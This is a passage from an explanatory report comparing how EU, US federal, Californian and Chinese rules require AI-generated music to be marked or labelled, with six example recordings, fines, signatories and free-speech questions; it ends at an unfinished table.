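The musician has to give listeners a visible notice, but the streaming service controls what appears on screen. The Commission says deployers should take "proportionate measures" to ensure the notice appears, such as agreeing terms with the companies that distribute their work. A large record company may be able to negotiate such terms, but an independent artist depends on the distributor's form including an AI field and the service displaying the answer, or else has to put a notice in the title or on the cover. It is unclear whether an artist who fully declared their use of AI would break the law if the service showed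 nothing.

### When a hobbyist becomes a deployer

People who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity have no duty to label deep fakes. Publishing something does not automatically make the activity professional. The Commission's examples of exempt use include deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. A student who posts a song with a cloned voice to amuse friends would normally be exempt.

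The Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit. If the same student sends songs to Spotify through a distributor and receives royalties every month, they are probably a deployer, even if they earn most of their money elsewhere. The Commission sets no minimum income, but someone who receives a few cents once a year could argue that this is not a regular benefit. A person who uploads hundreds of tracks in the hope of earning royalties might be running a business before they earn anything.

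The duty also covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will encounter their work, including those who post deep fakes on the globally accessible internet. An American songwriter who selects worldwide distribution would find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen listeners in the EU.

The hobbyist exemption does not affect the provider, so Suno must mark the student's songs whether the student is joking with friends or earning a living. If the student is only joking with friends, though, listeners may never see a label.

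### What does the Code require for audio?

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) separates the measures that signatories must carry out from optional ones. The main measures for music generators are below.

| Task | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a song | Digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark | Fingerprinting; the names of the AI system and provider |
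| Handling an uploaded file | Keep existing metadata marks where technically possible | None |
| Detecting marks | A tool that checks for every type of mark the provider uses | Forensic analysis of files whose marks are missing |
| Explaining the result | State clearly whether AI was involved and, where possible, which technique found it | Show how much of the content is AI-made, and where |
| Helping deployers | None | Let users add a visible or audible label |

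The Code normally requires two marks, and fingerprinting cannot replace either of them. Suno would not meet this requirement if it offered only the watermarks and fingerprints it has promised.

Keeping existing marks matters because song generators accept uploaded audio. If someone makes a song with one company's generator and reworks it with another's, the second company should preserve the first one's metadata. Signatories must also forbid users from intentionally removing metadata marks and must not offer tools for defeating them. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot guarantee what happens to a file after it leaves their service.

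Detection tools must generally be free. Providers with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their tool is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, researchers and several other groups always have free, unlimited access. Streaming services are not among those groups, so one that checks tens of thousands of tracks a day could have to pay a small provider to use its tool.

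Signatories must also keep older songs detectable. If a company replaces its detection tool, the new one must recognise the company's earlier marks. If the company closes, it must give its own tool to the authorities. This would be useful because companies often retire models, while the songs those models made can remain on streaming services for years.

The optional measures would do most to help the music industry apply its labels. A tool that showed which parts of a track were AI-made could help someone choose between "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", but a signatory can meet the Code's mandatory requirements without providing that information.

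### Who signed, and what does signing change?

In June, eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* said the Code's next test was whether major AI providers and content platforms would be willing to sign it. By 18 November, the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

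Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section, but most of the best-known companies in AI music are missing from the list of signatories. Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs, which all offer music generators, did not sign, and neither did Spotify, Deezer or any of the three major record companies. Hastings Music GmbH signed both sections.

These absences do not show that anyone is breaking the law. Spotify and Deezer are not deployers when they only carry other people's tracks, and a generator company may comply by other means. Some non-signatories also work with signatories. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google's head of EU government affairs, Massin (2026), lists ElevenLabs among the companies Google has been partnering with to promote trust across platforms. But the Code does not yet give the music industry a shared system, because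 the companies that would have to mark and display much of its AI music have not signed it.

The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have assessed the Code as adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on its measures throughout the EU, and authorities will mainly check whether signatories have carried out those measures. Authorities may also reduce a company's fine because it followed the Code.

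A company that doesn't sign the Code has to do more to show that it complies with the law. Different national authorities may assess its methods individually, and the European Commission expects it to compare those methods with the Code and explain any gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and access.

The Commission promises the Code's signatories legal certainty, but Bontcheva and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An authority could still find that a signatory had failed to meet the robustness requirement if, for example, its watermark disappeared whenever a streaming service compressed a song.

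### Dates, fines and enforcement

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, gave providers until 2 December to meet the marking and detection requirements for generators that were on the market before 2 August. Providers of newer systems and deployers got no extra time. A musician who made a deep fake with an older generator in September therefore had to label it, even if the file carried no mark.

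Suno had to mark songs from its September models immediately if those models formed a new AI system. If they were an update to its existing system, Suno could argue that it had until December. That extra time has ended, so the distinction no longer affects new songs.

The European Commission says that providers and deployers do not have to mark or label audio generated before 2 August. For deep fakes, the duty depends on the date of creation rather than release, so an artist could generate a song in July and release it in October without having to label it. The Commission encourages people to label older deep fakes voluntarily. A streaming service usually could not tell whether an unmarked track was generated in July or came from a provider that was breaking the law in December.

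The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A company of that size that offers a music generator and has a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. If a self-employed musician counts as a small business, someone with a turnover of €30,000 would face at most €900. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and how far the offender cooperated.

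National market surveillance authorities handle most cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build systems on their own general-purpose AI models. A model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose, in which case a national authority would probably supervise its provider. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules can complain, so a singer who hears an unlabelled imitation or a trade body that finds unmarked songs could ask an authority to investigate. The industry's July announcement gave them no way to do this.

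There is no clear sign of enforcement so far. The Commission's November updates to its pages on the Guidelines and the Code's signatories mention no investigation or fine under Article 50. This is only weak evidence that there has been no enforcement, because national authorities can open cases without the Commission announcing them. By 5 December, the marking duty had applied to older generators for only three days, leaving little time for a case about their unmarked songs.

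## What do US laws and bills require for AI-generated music?

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 50. Bills in Congress would make AI companies mark or label what their systems produce, but none has become law, so the main rules in force for AI music come from California. The state's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as most of the EU's transparency duties. The California law and the federal bills place duties on AI companies and large platforms. Unlike the EU rules, they would not require musicians to declare deep fakes.

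| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 | Must a generated song carry a hidden mark? | Must people see or hear a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Labeling Act of 2026 | Pending | Yes, if it could pass for human work | Yes, if it could pass for human work |
| COPIED Act of 2025 | Pending | Only if the user chooses | No |
| NO FAKES Act | Reintroduced in May 2026 | No | No |
| California's rules for AI companies | In force | Yes | No |
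| California's rules for large platforms | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Platforms must not strip marks | Yes, if the file carries a standard mark |

Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress passes them within a month, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, as the sponsors of the AI Labeling Act and the COPIED Act have already done once.

### The AI Labeling Act

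Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the first AI Labeling Act in 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). After that bill lapsed, Schatz introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) on 24 June 2026 with Republican John Curtis and Democrat Mark Warner. The new bill went to the commerce committee.

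The duties in the U.S. Senate bill apply to images, video and audio that meet two conditions. First, generative AI must have created or substantially modified the content in a way that materially changes the meaning or significance a reasonable person would take from it. Second, a reasonable person would have to believe that the content did not come from generative AI.

This definition does not depend on whether a singer exists, so it avoids the EU's difficulty over "existing" persons. A realistic vocal by an invented woman would probably meet the second condition because many listeners would take it for a human performance. An obviously robotic track would fall outside the bill. The first condition is harder to apply to music. Editing a recorded speech can reverse its meaning, but it is difficult to say whether generated strings behind a human singer change the "significance" of a song.

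For a song that meets both conditions, Suno would have to provide two disclosures. One is machine-readable and records the system, its version, and the date and time. The other must be clear and conspicuous to people and "embedded in the content". Read literally, this might require Suno to put a spoken announcement or another audible signal in the song itself, since a recording cannot display text and an icon in a streaming app is not part of the recording.

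The bill has no lighter rule for music, satire or other artistic work. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would enforce these duties, could create exceptions, such as one for trivial content. It could also approve technical standards and treat any company that follows them as complying. A working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have a year from its creation to publish such standards. The FTC might therefore allow something less intrusive than an announcement in every song, but the bill would not require it to.

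Large platforms would have to tell users when content carries the machine-readable disclosure, and they could not remove it. The requirement would cover platforms that have at least 10 million monthly US users or annual revenue above $1.5 billion, and that are "predominantly" forums where users share or search for content. YouTube clearly fits that description. Spotify is less certain, because its listeners mostly play recordings that distributors deliver, although the definition also mentions "content aggregation" services. Music Business Worldwide notes that the bill does not name music streaming services. Covered platforms would have to flag only songs that still carried the disclosure, so a track could go unlabelled if a musician accidentally destroyed the disclosure while mixing.

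The bill forbids helping to circumvent a required disclosure by knowingly distributing undisclosed AI content for financial benefit. This could cover a musician who deliberately removes Suno's mark from a song and collects royalties on it. The bill also forbids knowingly passing off human work as AI-made for financial benefit.

Under the bill, the FTC would pursue AI companies and platforms that failed to disclose. If someone tampered with or falsified a disclosure, the US Attorney General, a state attorney general, or an AI company or platform harmed by the tampering could sue. Damages would be up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or, if the attorney general chose, up to $25,000 for each violation, and a court could triple them for a repeat offence within three years. The bill would not give singers a right to sue over unlabelled imitations.

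The bill's supporters include SAG-AFTRA, which announced the voluntary industry labels with seven other organisations just over two weeks later. Three groups for songwriters and composers also back it, although it would do little about AI songwriting. If a human band records lyrics and a melody that AI wrote, for example, the recording would not count as audio that an AI system created or modified.

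### The COPIED Act leaves the choice to users

The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act (COPIED Act) has closer ties to the creative industries. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced it in July 2024 with support from music, entertainment and journalism groups, according to the law firm Mintz's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce Bill to Address AI Deepfakes* (2024). Mintz thought the bill was unlikely to pass in that Congress. It did not pass, and the same senators reintroduced it in April 2025. In June 2026, the bill-tracking site LegisLetter's *S. 1396* (2025) still listed the bill's April 2025 referral to committee as its latest action.

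The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) would require companies that offer AI tools commercially to let users attach information about where content came from. If a user chose to attach it, the company would have to make it machine-readable and hard to remove. These duties would start two years after the bill became law.

The bill is a weak way to reveal AI music because artists could choose whether to mark generated tracks. Someone who wanted listeners to think they had sung a generated track could leave it unmarked. The bill also does not require a notice that listeners can see or hear. It needs no exemption for artistic work because it does not compel artists to disclose anything.

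The platform rule could make more difference. It would bar large platforms from removing provenance information or separating it from the content so that users can't access it. The rule would cover websites and apps with annual revenue of at least $50 million, or with 25 million monthly active users in at least three of the previous 12 months. Spotify and Apple Music would almost certainly qualify, because the definition isn't limited to services where users share content with each other. They would have to keep a songwriter's mark accessible even if their usual audio processing discarded such data.

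Musicians could also use the bill to protect human recordings. If a band attached provenance information to an album, AI companies could not knowingly train commercial systems on it unless the copyright owner expressly consented and the companies followed any payment terms. The owner could sue for compensation, and the FTC or a state attorney general could also enforce the rule. This protection helps explain why creative industries support the bill even though it would put few labels on AI music.

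Neither bill is specific to music. A more recent labelling proposal, the REAL Act of December 2025, would require disclaimers only on AI content from federal officials and agencies, according to Congress.wiki (2025).

### Why the NO FAKES Act is not a labelling law

People often discuss the NO FAKES Act alongside these bills, but it deals with permission rather than disclosure. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to Music Business Worldwide. Universal, Sony, Warner and Spotify support it.

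A song that uses a cloned voice can have the singer's consent without disclosing the clone to listeners, or the reverse. If a singer licenses a clone of her voice for an album, she has consented, but listeners may still believe that she recorded it in a studio. A labelling law could require the record company or the AI generator to tell them. If a stranger clones her voice without permission, writing "AI" on the cover informs listeners but does not replace her consent. An invented singer raises no question of consent because no real person is being imitated.

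### How California dropped its visible label

California passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. In October 2025, AB 853 added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models and makers of recording devices. The legislature also delayed the start date from 1 January 2026 to August, as part of amendments that narrowed the bill, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). On 30 September 2026, California amended the rules again through SB 1000 and AB 2713. SB 1000 took effect immediately, so the version of the rules for AI companies that began to apply in August lasted 59 days.

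For those 59 days, the Act covered companies whose publicly available generators had more than one million monthly visitors or users. TechInformed's report on the August rules describes one visible disclosure and one hidden one. Companies had to offer users the option of adding the visible notice. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, as published by Public.Law, the notice had to be clear, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. Because users could decline to add it, the option did little to stop anyone determined to pass off a generated song as their own.

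SB 1000 removed this option. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, justified the change in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). He argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. His concern applies equally to the music industry's black and white tiles. California will still require large platforms to turn hidden marks into notices that their users can see, starting in 2027.

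### What the hidden mark contains

SB 1000 also removed the user threshold. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. A developer whose experimental song generator has 300 users therefore has the same basic duties as Suno.

The developer must put a hidden disclosure in any audio that the system creates or alters, to the extent technically feasible. It must give:

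- the name of the company or other provider
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The disclosure can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The disclosure must be extremely hard to remove or tamper with, and it must work with widely recognised industry standards. California does not require a particular technique.

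The last item on the list is the closest California comes to distinguishing "AI-Generated" from "AI-Assisted", but it describes a file at one stage of production. If a singer uploads her vocal and Suno adds a piano, Suno might record that it altered the content. If she generates the piano separately, Suno would record that it created the piano, even if she later mixes it quietly under ten human performances. Someone choosing an industry label would still have to listen to the finished track or ask her how she made it.

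Minor modifications do not need a mark. For sound, the list of these includes noise removal and file conversion but omits equalisation and dynamic range compression, which are routine in music production. A company whose generator also adjusts the tone of human recordings might therefore have to mark those recordings. A program that only masters audio, however, may not count as generative AI.

The developer must also provide a free tool that checks for these marks, or direct users to a suitable third-party one. People must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and other software must be able to use the tool automatically. A distributor could in principle build several such tools into its upload form and check each song before delivery. But each tool is only required to recognise its own company's output, so a negative result from Suno's tool would not show that a song contained no AI-generated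 material.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains SB 1000's rules for companies that license a generator from another company. If Suno knew that a licensee had altered Suno's system so that songs no longer carried the required mark, it would have 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. After receiving a notice, the licensee would have 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to tell Suno which it had done. If the licensee did neither, Suno would have to report it to the state attorney general. Suno would not have to monitor its licensees for violations.

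The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that left its songs unmarked for 30 days could owe $150,000 before legal costs. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but musicians, record companies and listeners cannot sue under this provision. Courts must drop penalty cases from before 30 September if the conduct would be lawful under the new rules, which protects a company that failed to offer the visible label in August.

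These rules have much in common with the EU's marking duty. In the California Senate's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three experts who chaired the EU Code's working group on marking describe the European rules as aligned with California's (the law actually took effect on August 2). The developer of a music generator could probably build one system for both. But meeting one set of rules may not satisfy the other, because California requires specific information in the mark and the EU does not.

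The Act has no exemption for artistic work. It originally excluded services that provided exclusively "non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive" experiences, but SB 1000 kept only the exclusion for video games. Musicians may have little reason to object to an inaudible mark, although a platform could later use it to show a label they would rather avoid.

### Recording devices and downloadable models

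From January 2027, websites that let Californians download AI models may not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The rule could reduce the supply of unmarked music from models that people run at home, a problem that the EU's marking duty only partly addresses. But it applies only when a site knows that a model does not comply, and people could still use copies they already have or get the model elsewhere.

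A year later, makers of phones, voice recorders and other recording devices must start adding hidden disclosures by default to what their devices capture, as far as technically feasible. The rule applies to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. A songwriter's phone demo could then carry a mark showing when she recorded it and on which device. The industry labels have no equivalent for human music. But the mark would not prove that a person performed the song, because a phone can record an AI song playing through a loudspeaker.

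### Does California's law cover Spotify?

From 1 January 2027, a "large online platform" must check the content it distributes for provenance data and tell users if the data identifies AI-generated or substantially altered content. Under AB 2713 (text in CalMatters, 2026), the platform must name the AI system, where applicable, and let users inspect the data in its own app, through a link to another site or as a download. Where technically possible, it must not knowingly strip the data. It can ignore any mark that neither follows nor works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

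The definition covers social media platforms, file-sharing platforms, services for messaging more than 100 people at once, and stand-alone search engines, if they had more than two million monthly users during the previous year. Music streaming services have enough users but do not fit easily into any of these categories. Spotify's listeners mostly stream a catalogue that record companies and distributors supply, and do not send each other the recordings as files.

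The bill's history also suggests that the law may not cover Spotify. The May 2025 version covered any large "content-sharing platform", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). That phrase could plausibly have included Spotify. The enacted law instead refers to a "file-sharing platform", which sounds more like a service for exchanging documents or uploaded audio. Legislators also removed several proposed duties for platforms before passing the bill.

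Until September 2026, the Act expressly excluded certain streaming services. SB 1000 deleted that exclusion, but a service still has to fit one of the four categories before it has any platform duties. A regulator could argue that some streaming services do fit, because legislators would not have needed to exclude services that the Act never covered. But the old exclusion applied to the whole Act, including the rules for AI companies, so it might simply have protected a streaming company that generated its own material.

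Spotify and Apple Music therefore probably fall outside the platform rules, at least for ordinary catalogue music. TikTok is covered as a social media platform, and YouTube very likely is too. SoundCloud has a weaker case for exclusion than Spotify because musicians upload recordings to it directly. From January, a Suno song could carry a notice on TikTok but not on Spotify, even if its hidden mark was intact on both. Spotify would still have duties as an AI company if it offered Californians a song generator.

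California's rules also don't require distributors or record companies to declare AI use. A distributor would not normally be a large online platform. If it accidentally removed the mark while converting a file, every service further along the chain would receive an unmarked song.

### The effort to displace state laws

Federal preemption could remove California's rules before they have much effect. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law can override state law, either expressly or because the two conflict. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In September, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and leading Republicans still wanted a pause on state AI regulation.

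In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to block these laws.

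The administration and California still took very different approaches in the autumn of 2026. In late September, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. In early October the firm was still advising businesses to treat California's new laws as the rules they would operate under in the coming year, so the administration's effort had not displaced the state's rules by then.

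Neither the AI Labeling Act nor the COPIED Act contains a clause that would override state disclosure laws. If either passed, California could probably keep its rules unless a company could not obey both the state and federal requirements. If Congress instead passed a general ban on state AI regulation without a federal labelling rule, Suno would lose its main US duty to mark its music, and American listeners would depend on the industry's voluntary disclosures.

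### Can the government compel a label on a song?

The First Amendment protects music, and it restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A musician could object that a compulsory AI label forces them to add an unwanted statement to their work. The same objection arose over the record-labelling bills of the 1980s and 1990s.

Courts give governments more freedom to require factual disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under this test, a government can compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement reasonably serves an aim such as preventing deception and is not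 unjustified or unduly burdensome. For other compelled speech, the government usually must pass a stricter test, which it often fails.

One difficulty for labeling laws is that a song is not an advertisement. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected an Illinois law that required a large "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. The judges did not consider the sticker purely factual, because deciding which games were sexually explicit involved opinion. They also found that it covered more of the box than the state could justify.

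Whether a file came from an AI system is much more clearly factual. Suno knows whether its software generated a song, and saying so does not judge the song's quality or morality. A law would be harder to defend if it made someone decide whether AI supplied the "primary portion" of a recording's creative elements. If a state copied the July definitions, a producer who had spent weeks shaping generated sounds could argue that the "AI-Generated" label was a disputed opinion about who had created the music.

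The government needs a sufficient reason to require even an accurate label. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), an appeals court blocked Vermont's mandatory labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The state had cited consumers' wish to know, not a health or safety concern, and the court held that curiosity alone did not justify requiring the labels. Under that reasoning, a law requiring AI labels would need more support than the second Deezer survey, in which 80% of people wanted them. But in *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), a different appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, which also tell shoppers something they cannot see or taste.

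Supporters of AI labels can argue that people are mistaken about what they are hearing, which is a better justification than curiosity. If almost nobody can distinguish a generated singer from a real one, a plain notice prevents a false belief about the product, which is close to the purpose the Supreme Court accepted in *Zauderer*. This argument is strongest for songs with realistic vocals and weaker for electronic instrumentals, whose listeners may have no particular belief about how the producer made the sounds.

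The form of the label also matters. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked most of a state law on election deepfakes. The law required parody videos to carry a disclosure in text as large as any other on screen, and the judge found that this could fill the screen and obscure the joke. He initially left in place a rule for disclosures in audio-only messages, but ruled against the law in August 2025. Courts protect political speech, including election parody, especially strongly, so the case does not settle what a state may require of a pop song.

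It does suggest that an announcement inside the music would be at greater legal risk than an icon beside the title. That is a problem for the AI Labeling Act if "embedded in the content" means an audible notice. The bill bars courts from imposing a prior restraint, an order blocking speech in advance, but this does not answer an objection to compelled speech. California's hidden mark is easier to defend because listeners hear no difference and the duty falls on the software company.

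The First Amendment restricts governments, not trade bodies. The IFPI and the RIAA can therefore ask their members to decide whether a saxophone solo is a "key" performance, but a legislature that required them to make the same decision would have to defend that requirement in court.

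## Would the same song be labelled alike under each set of rules?

A song released worldwide has to comply with EU and Californian law at the same time. It may also have to comply with the rules in China, which has required labels on AI-generated audio since September 2025. The industry icons would come on top of all three. Six recordings show how far these demands overlap:

1. an instrumental made wholly from a prompt
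2. a human-written song with an invented AI lead singer
3. a song that uses a clone of a famous voice
4. human vocals and lead instruments over AI-made strings
5. AI-written lyrics performed by humans
6. a human recording mastered with AI

Suppose a musician who earns regular royalties makes all six after 2 December 2026, using AI tools publicly available in all three places, and releases them on ordinary music streaming services.

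### What China requires

China's measures build on its earlier rules for "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for AI-made media. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, those rules already required hidden labels, and perceptible ones where the public was likely to be confused. The new measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), divide responsibility for labelling among the company that runs the generator, the person who publishes the content and the platform that carries it.

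The generator company can label a song with a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the start, middle or end, or with a notice in its app. If users can download the song, the file must also contain a perceptible label. That label seems to need to be audible, because an audio file can't display text.

Under a mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a spoken notice must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, at normal speaking speed. The rhythmic signal is short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Without a pause between the letters it is Morse code for "L", so few listeners are likely to decode it. An appendix lists music creation and voice imitation among the typical services that need perceptible labels because they might mislead people. The appendix isn't binding, but the provider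 of a song generator would struggle to argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

Under the measures, a user who doesn't want a single to open with a voice announcing AI can ask for a file without the perceptible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The company may supply this file if its service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

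That hidden label is a metadata field called "AIGC". It holds the company's name or code, a unique number for the song, and a value showing whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. China encourages watermarks but does not require them, so its minimum is weaker than the EU Code's. The measures ban both the malicious removal of labels and tools for removing them.

Musicians must declare AI-generated content when they publish it through a platform. The platform must check the file's metadata, and what listeners see depends on the evidence:

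- If the metadata identifies AI-generated content, the notice must say that it is AI-generated.
- If the metadata does not, but the uploader declares AI use, the notice must say that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a perceptible label or other traces of AI, the notice must say that it suspects AI generation.

An honest declaration that a song is AI-made leads to a more tentative notice than a metadata field marking it as AI-made. The measures require platforms to act on traces of AI they detect, but don't expressly require them to search for any.

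Music streaming services appear to count as platforms, because the standard covers online services that disseminate content. California's four categories of platform are much narrower. It is less clear whether a record company that delivers a catalogue under contract is a "user" who must declare AI content.

The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. When they took effect, AI developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and the social platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu took steps such as adding watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). None of the four is primarily a music streaming service, so their steps give little indication of how regulators would treat an unlabelled song.

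### The six recordings compared

In the table, "on the vocal" and "on the strings" mean that the AI company must mark the file its system produces, not the finished mix.

| Recording | Industry label | EU hidden mark, Article 50(2) | EU deep-fake notice, Article 50(4) | California hidden mark | China's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt-only instrumental | AI-Generated | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
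| 2. Invented AI lead singer | AI-Generated | Yes, on the vocal | Uncertain; yes on the Commission's reading | Yes, on the vocal | Yes |
| 3. Clone of a famous voice | AI-Generated; uncertain if a person sang the part first | Yes, on the vocal | Yes | Yes, on the vocal | Yes |
| 4. AI strings behind humans | AI-Assisted | Yes, on the strings | Uncertain; probably no | Yes, on the strings | Uncertain; probably yes |
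| 5. AI lyrics, human performance | None | Only on the written lyrics | No | No | Uncertain; probably only on the written lyrics |
| 6. AI mastering | Probably none | Probably no | No | Uncertain | Uncertain; probably no |

### An instrumental with no players

Everyone would treat the first recording as AI music. It is unclear whether the musician must disclose this to European listeners, because that depends on whether the track is a deep fake.

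The European Commission defines "events" as realistic scenes, which can involve people and places. A techno track probably doesn't resemble one, while a piano piece that sounds like a recital is a closer case. The prompt could settle the matter. If a musician asks for applause and clinking glasses and releases the result as a night at a jazz club, the track resembles an event that could have happened, and the musician would probably have to disclose that it was made with AI.

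The industry label ignores these differences. The techno track, the piano piece and the imaginary concert would all get "AI-Generated".

### The invented singer and the cloned star

The second recording gets the "AI-Generated" label because software sings the lead, even though a person wrote the song. Whether the EU requires disclosure depends on a disputed question, whether an invented singer resembles an "existing" person. The European Commission's position is fairly clear from one of its examples, which treats a video of a "realistic synthetic influencer" testing a sponsored product as a deep fake. An invented singer is no less realistic than an invented influencer, although people may rely on an influencer's advice when they buy something. The wording of the Act still gives the musician an argument for not disclosing the vocal. In China the musician would have to declare it, whether or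 not the singer resembles anyone.

The cloned voice is clearly a deep fake if it is convincing. The Commission's examples include audio with cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters, and a cloned singer is a closely similar case. The musician has to disclose the cloned voice, and the company behind the cloning tool has to mark the tool's output.

The industry label is the uncertain one here. If software generates the vocal from written lyrics, the recording is "AI-Generated". But if a session singer performs every phrase and then uses software to replace the sound of her voice with the star's, she has arguably "performed the lead vocal", as the IFPI definition of "AI-Assisted" requires. ARIA's chart rules in Australia take a similar view of voice-to-voice tools, but the July definitions don't mention such tools. A clone that keeps a real singer's timing and breathing may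 well be more convincing than one built from text, yet it could get the milder label.

### Strings behind a human singer

"AI-Assisted" seems designed for the fourth recording. The artist or record company would declare the strings, and the streaming service would show the white tile. The label could change if the strings played the part everyone remembers, because they might then be a "key instrumental performance".

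The European Commission says that films in which real actors play against an AI-generated background are not deep fakes. Quiet AI-generated strings behind a real singer are much like that background. The Commission's warning about simulated performances supports calling the song a deep fake, but the film comparison fits most pop songs better. The exception is a song whose artist credits a string quartet that does not exist, because the credit would mislead listeners about who took part.

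How much of a song the AI company must mark depends on how the producer works. If she uploads the recording to have strings added, the company must mark all of it. If she generates the strings separately, the company must mark only the strings, even though the two songs could sound identical.

A record company might instead build its own string generator for use in its studios. The Commission treats a company as a provider if it puts its own system into service under its own name, so the record company would have to do the marking itself. The system's final output must be marked, but drafts that never leave a closed production workflow need not be.

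China's measures apply to audio "generated or synthesized using AI technology". They set no minimum share of AI content and don't specify how to treat a mix. A cautious musician would declare the strings, and the platform would then tell listeners that the content may be AI-generated. That label would describe the record poorly, because people sing and play nearly everything on it.

### AI lyrics and AI mastering

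When humans perform AI-written lyrics, no rule clearly requires a label on the recording. Article 50(2) covers text, so the company behind the chatbot that wrote the lyrics must mark them, but the mark is lost when somebody sings them. California's marking duty covers only images, video and audio, so it does not apply to lyrics.

In China, the chatbot company must also label the text if its service could mislead the public. The measures don't address the lyrics that many streaming services display while a song plays, but a strict regulator might expect the musician to declare those words even though humans made every sound.

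The EU has a separate disclosure duty for AI-written text, but it applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says this duty does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, and it would not cover most lyrics either. It is less clear whether it would cover the lyrics of a protest song published on a campaign's website.

The result for mastering is almost the opposite, clear in the EU but doubtful in California. Ordinary mastering largely falls under the EU's exceptions for editing. The Commission also says that a radio broadcast with AI-adjusted volume and noise levels is not a deep fake, as long as the speakers' words and manner of speaking stay the same. The industry definitions probably exclude mastering too.

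California's list of minor modifications leaves out most mastering work. It includes changes to brightness, a term engineers also use for sound, but puts them beside contrast and colour, so legislators evidently meant pictures. A mastering company therefore has to argue instead that its software is not generative AI. The text of the law published by CalMatters defines generative AI as a system that can produce synthetic content emulating its training data. A program that only analyses a song and adjusts its loudness and tone might not meet this definition.

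The argument fails if a song generator makes the same adjustment as an extra feature, because the system as a whole is generative. The required mark would record that the system "altered" the file, but not by how much. When large platforms start checking for substantially altered content in 2027, they would not be able to tell from the mark whether the software had turned up the volume or replaced the singer.

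China's measures have no exception for editing, but mastering does not obviously generate or synthesise anything. The standard's list of typical services ends with those that generate or "significantly alter" content, which suggests that ordinary mastering is not covered.

### What each rule looks for

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act |
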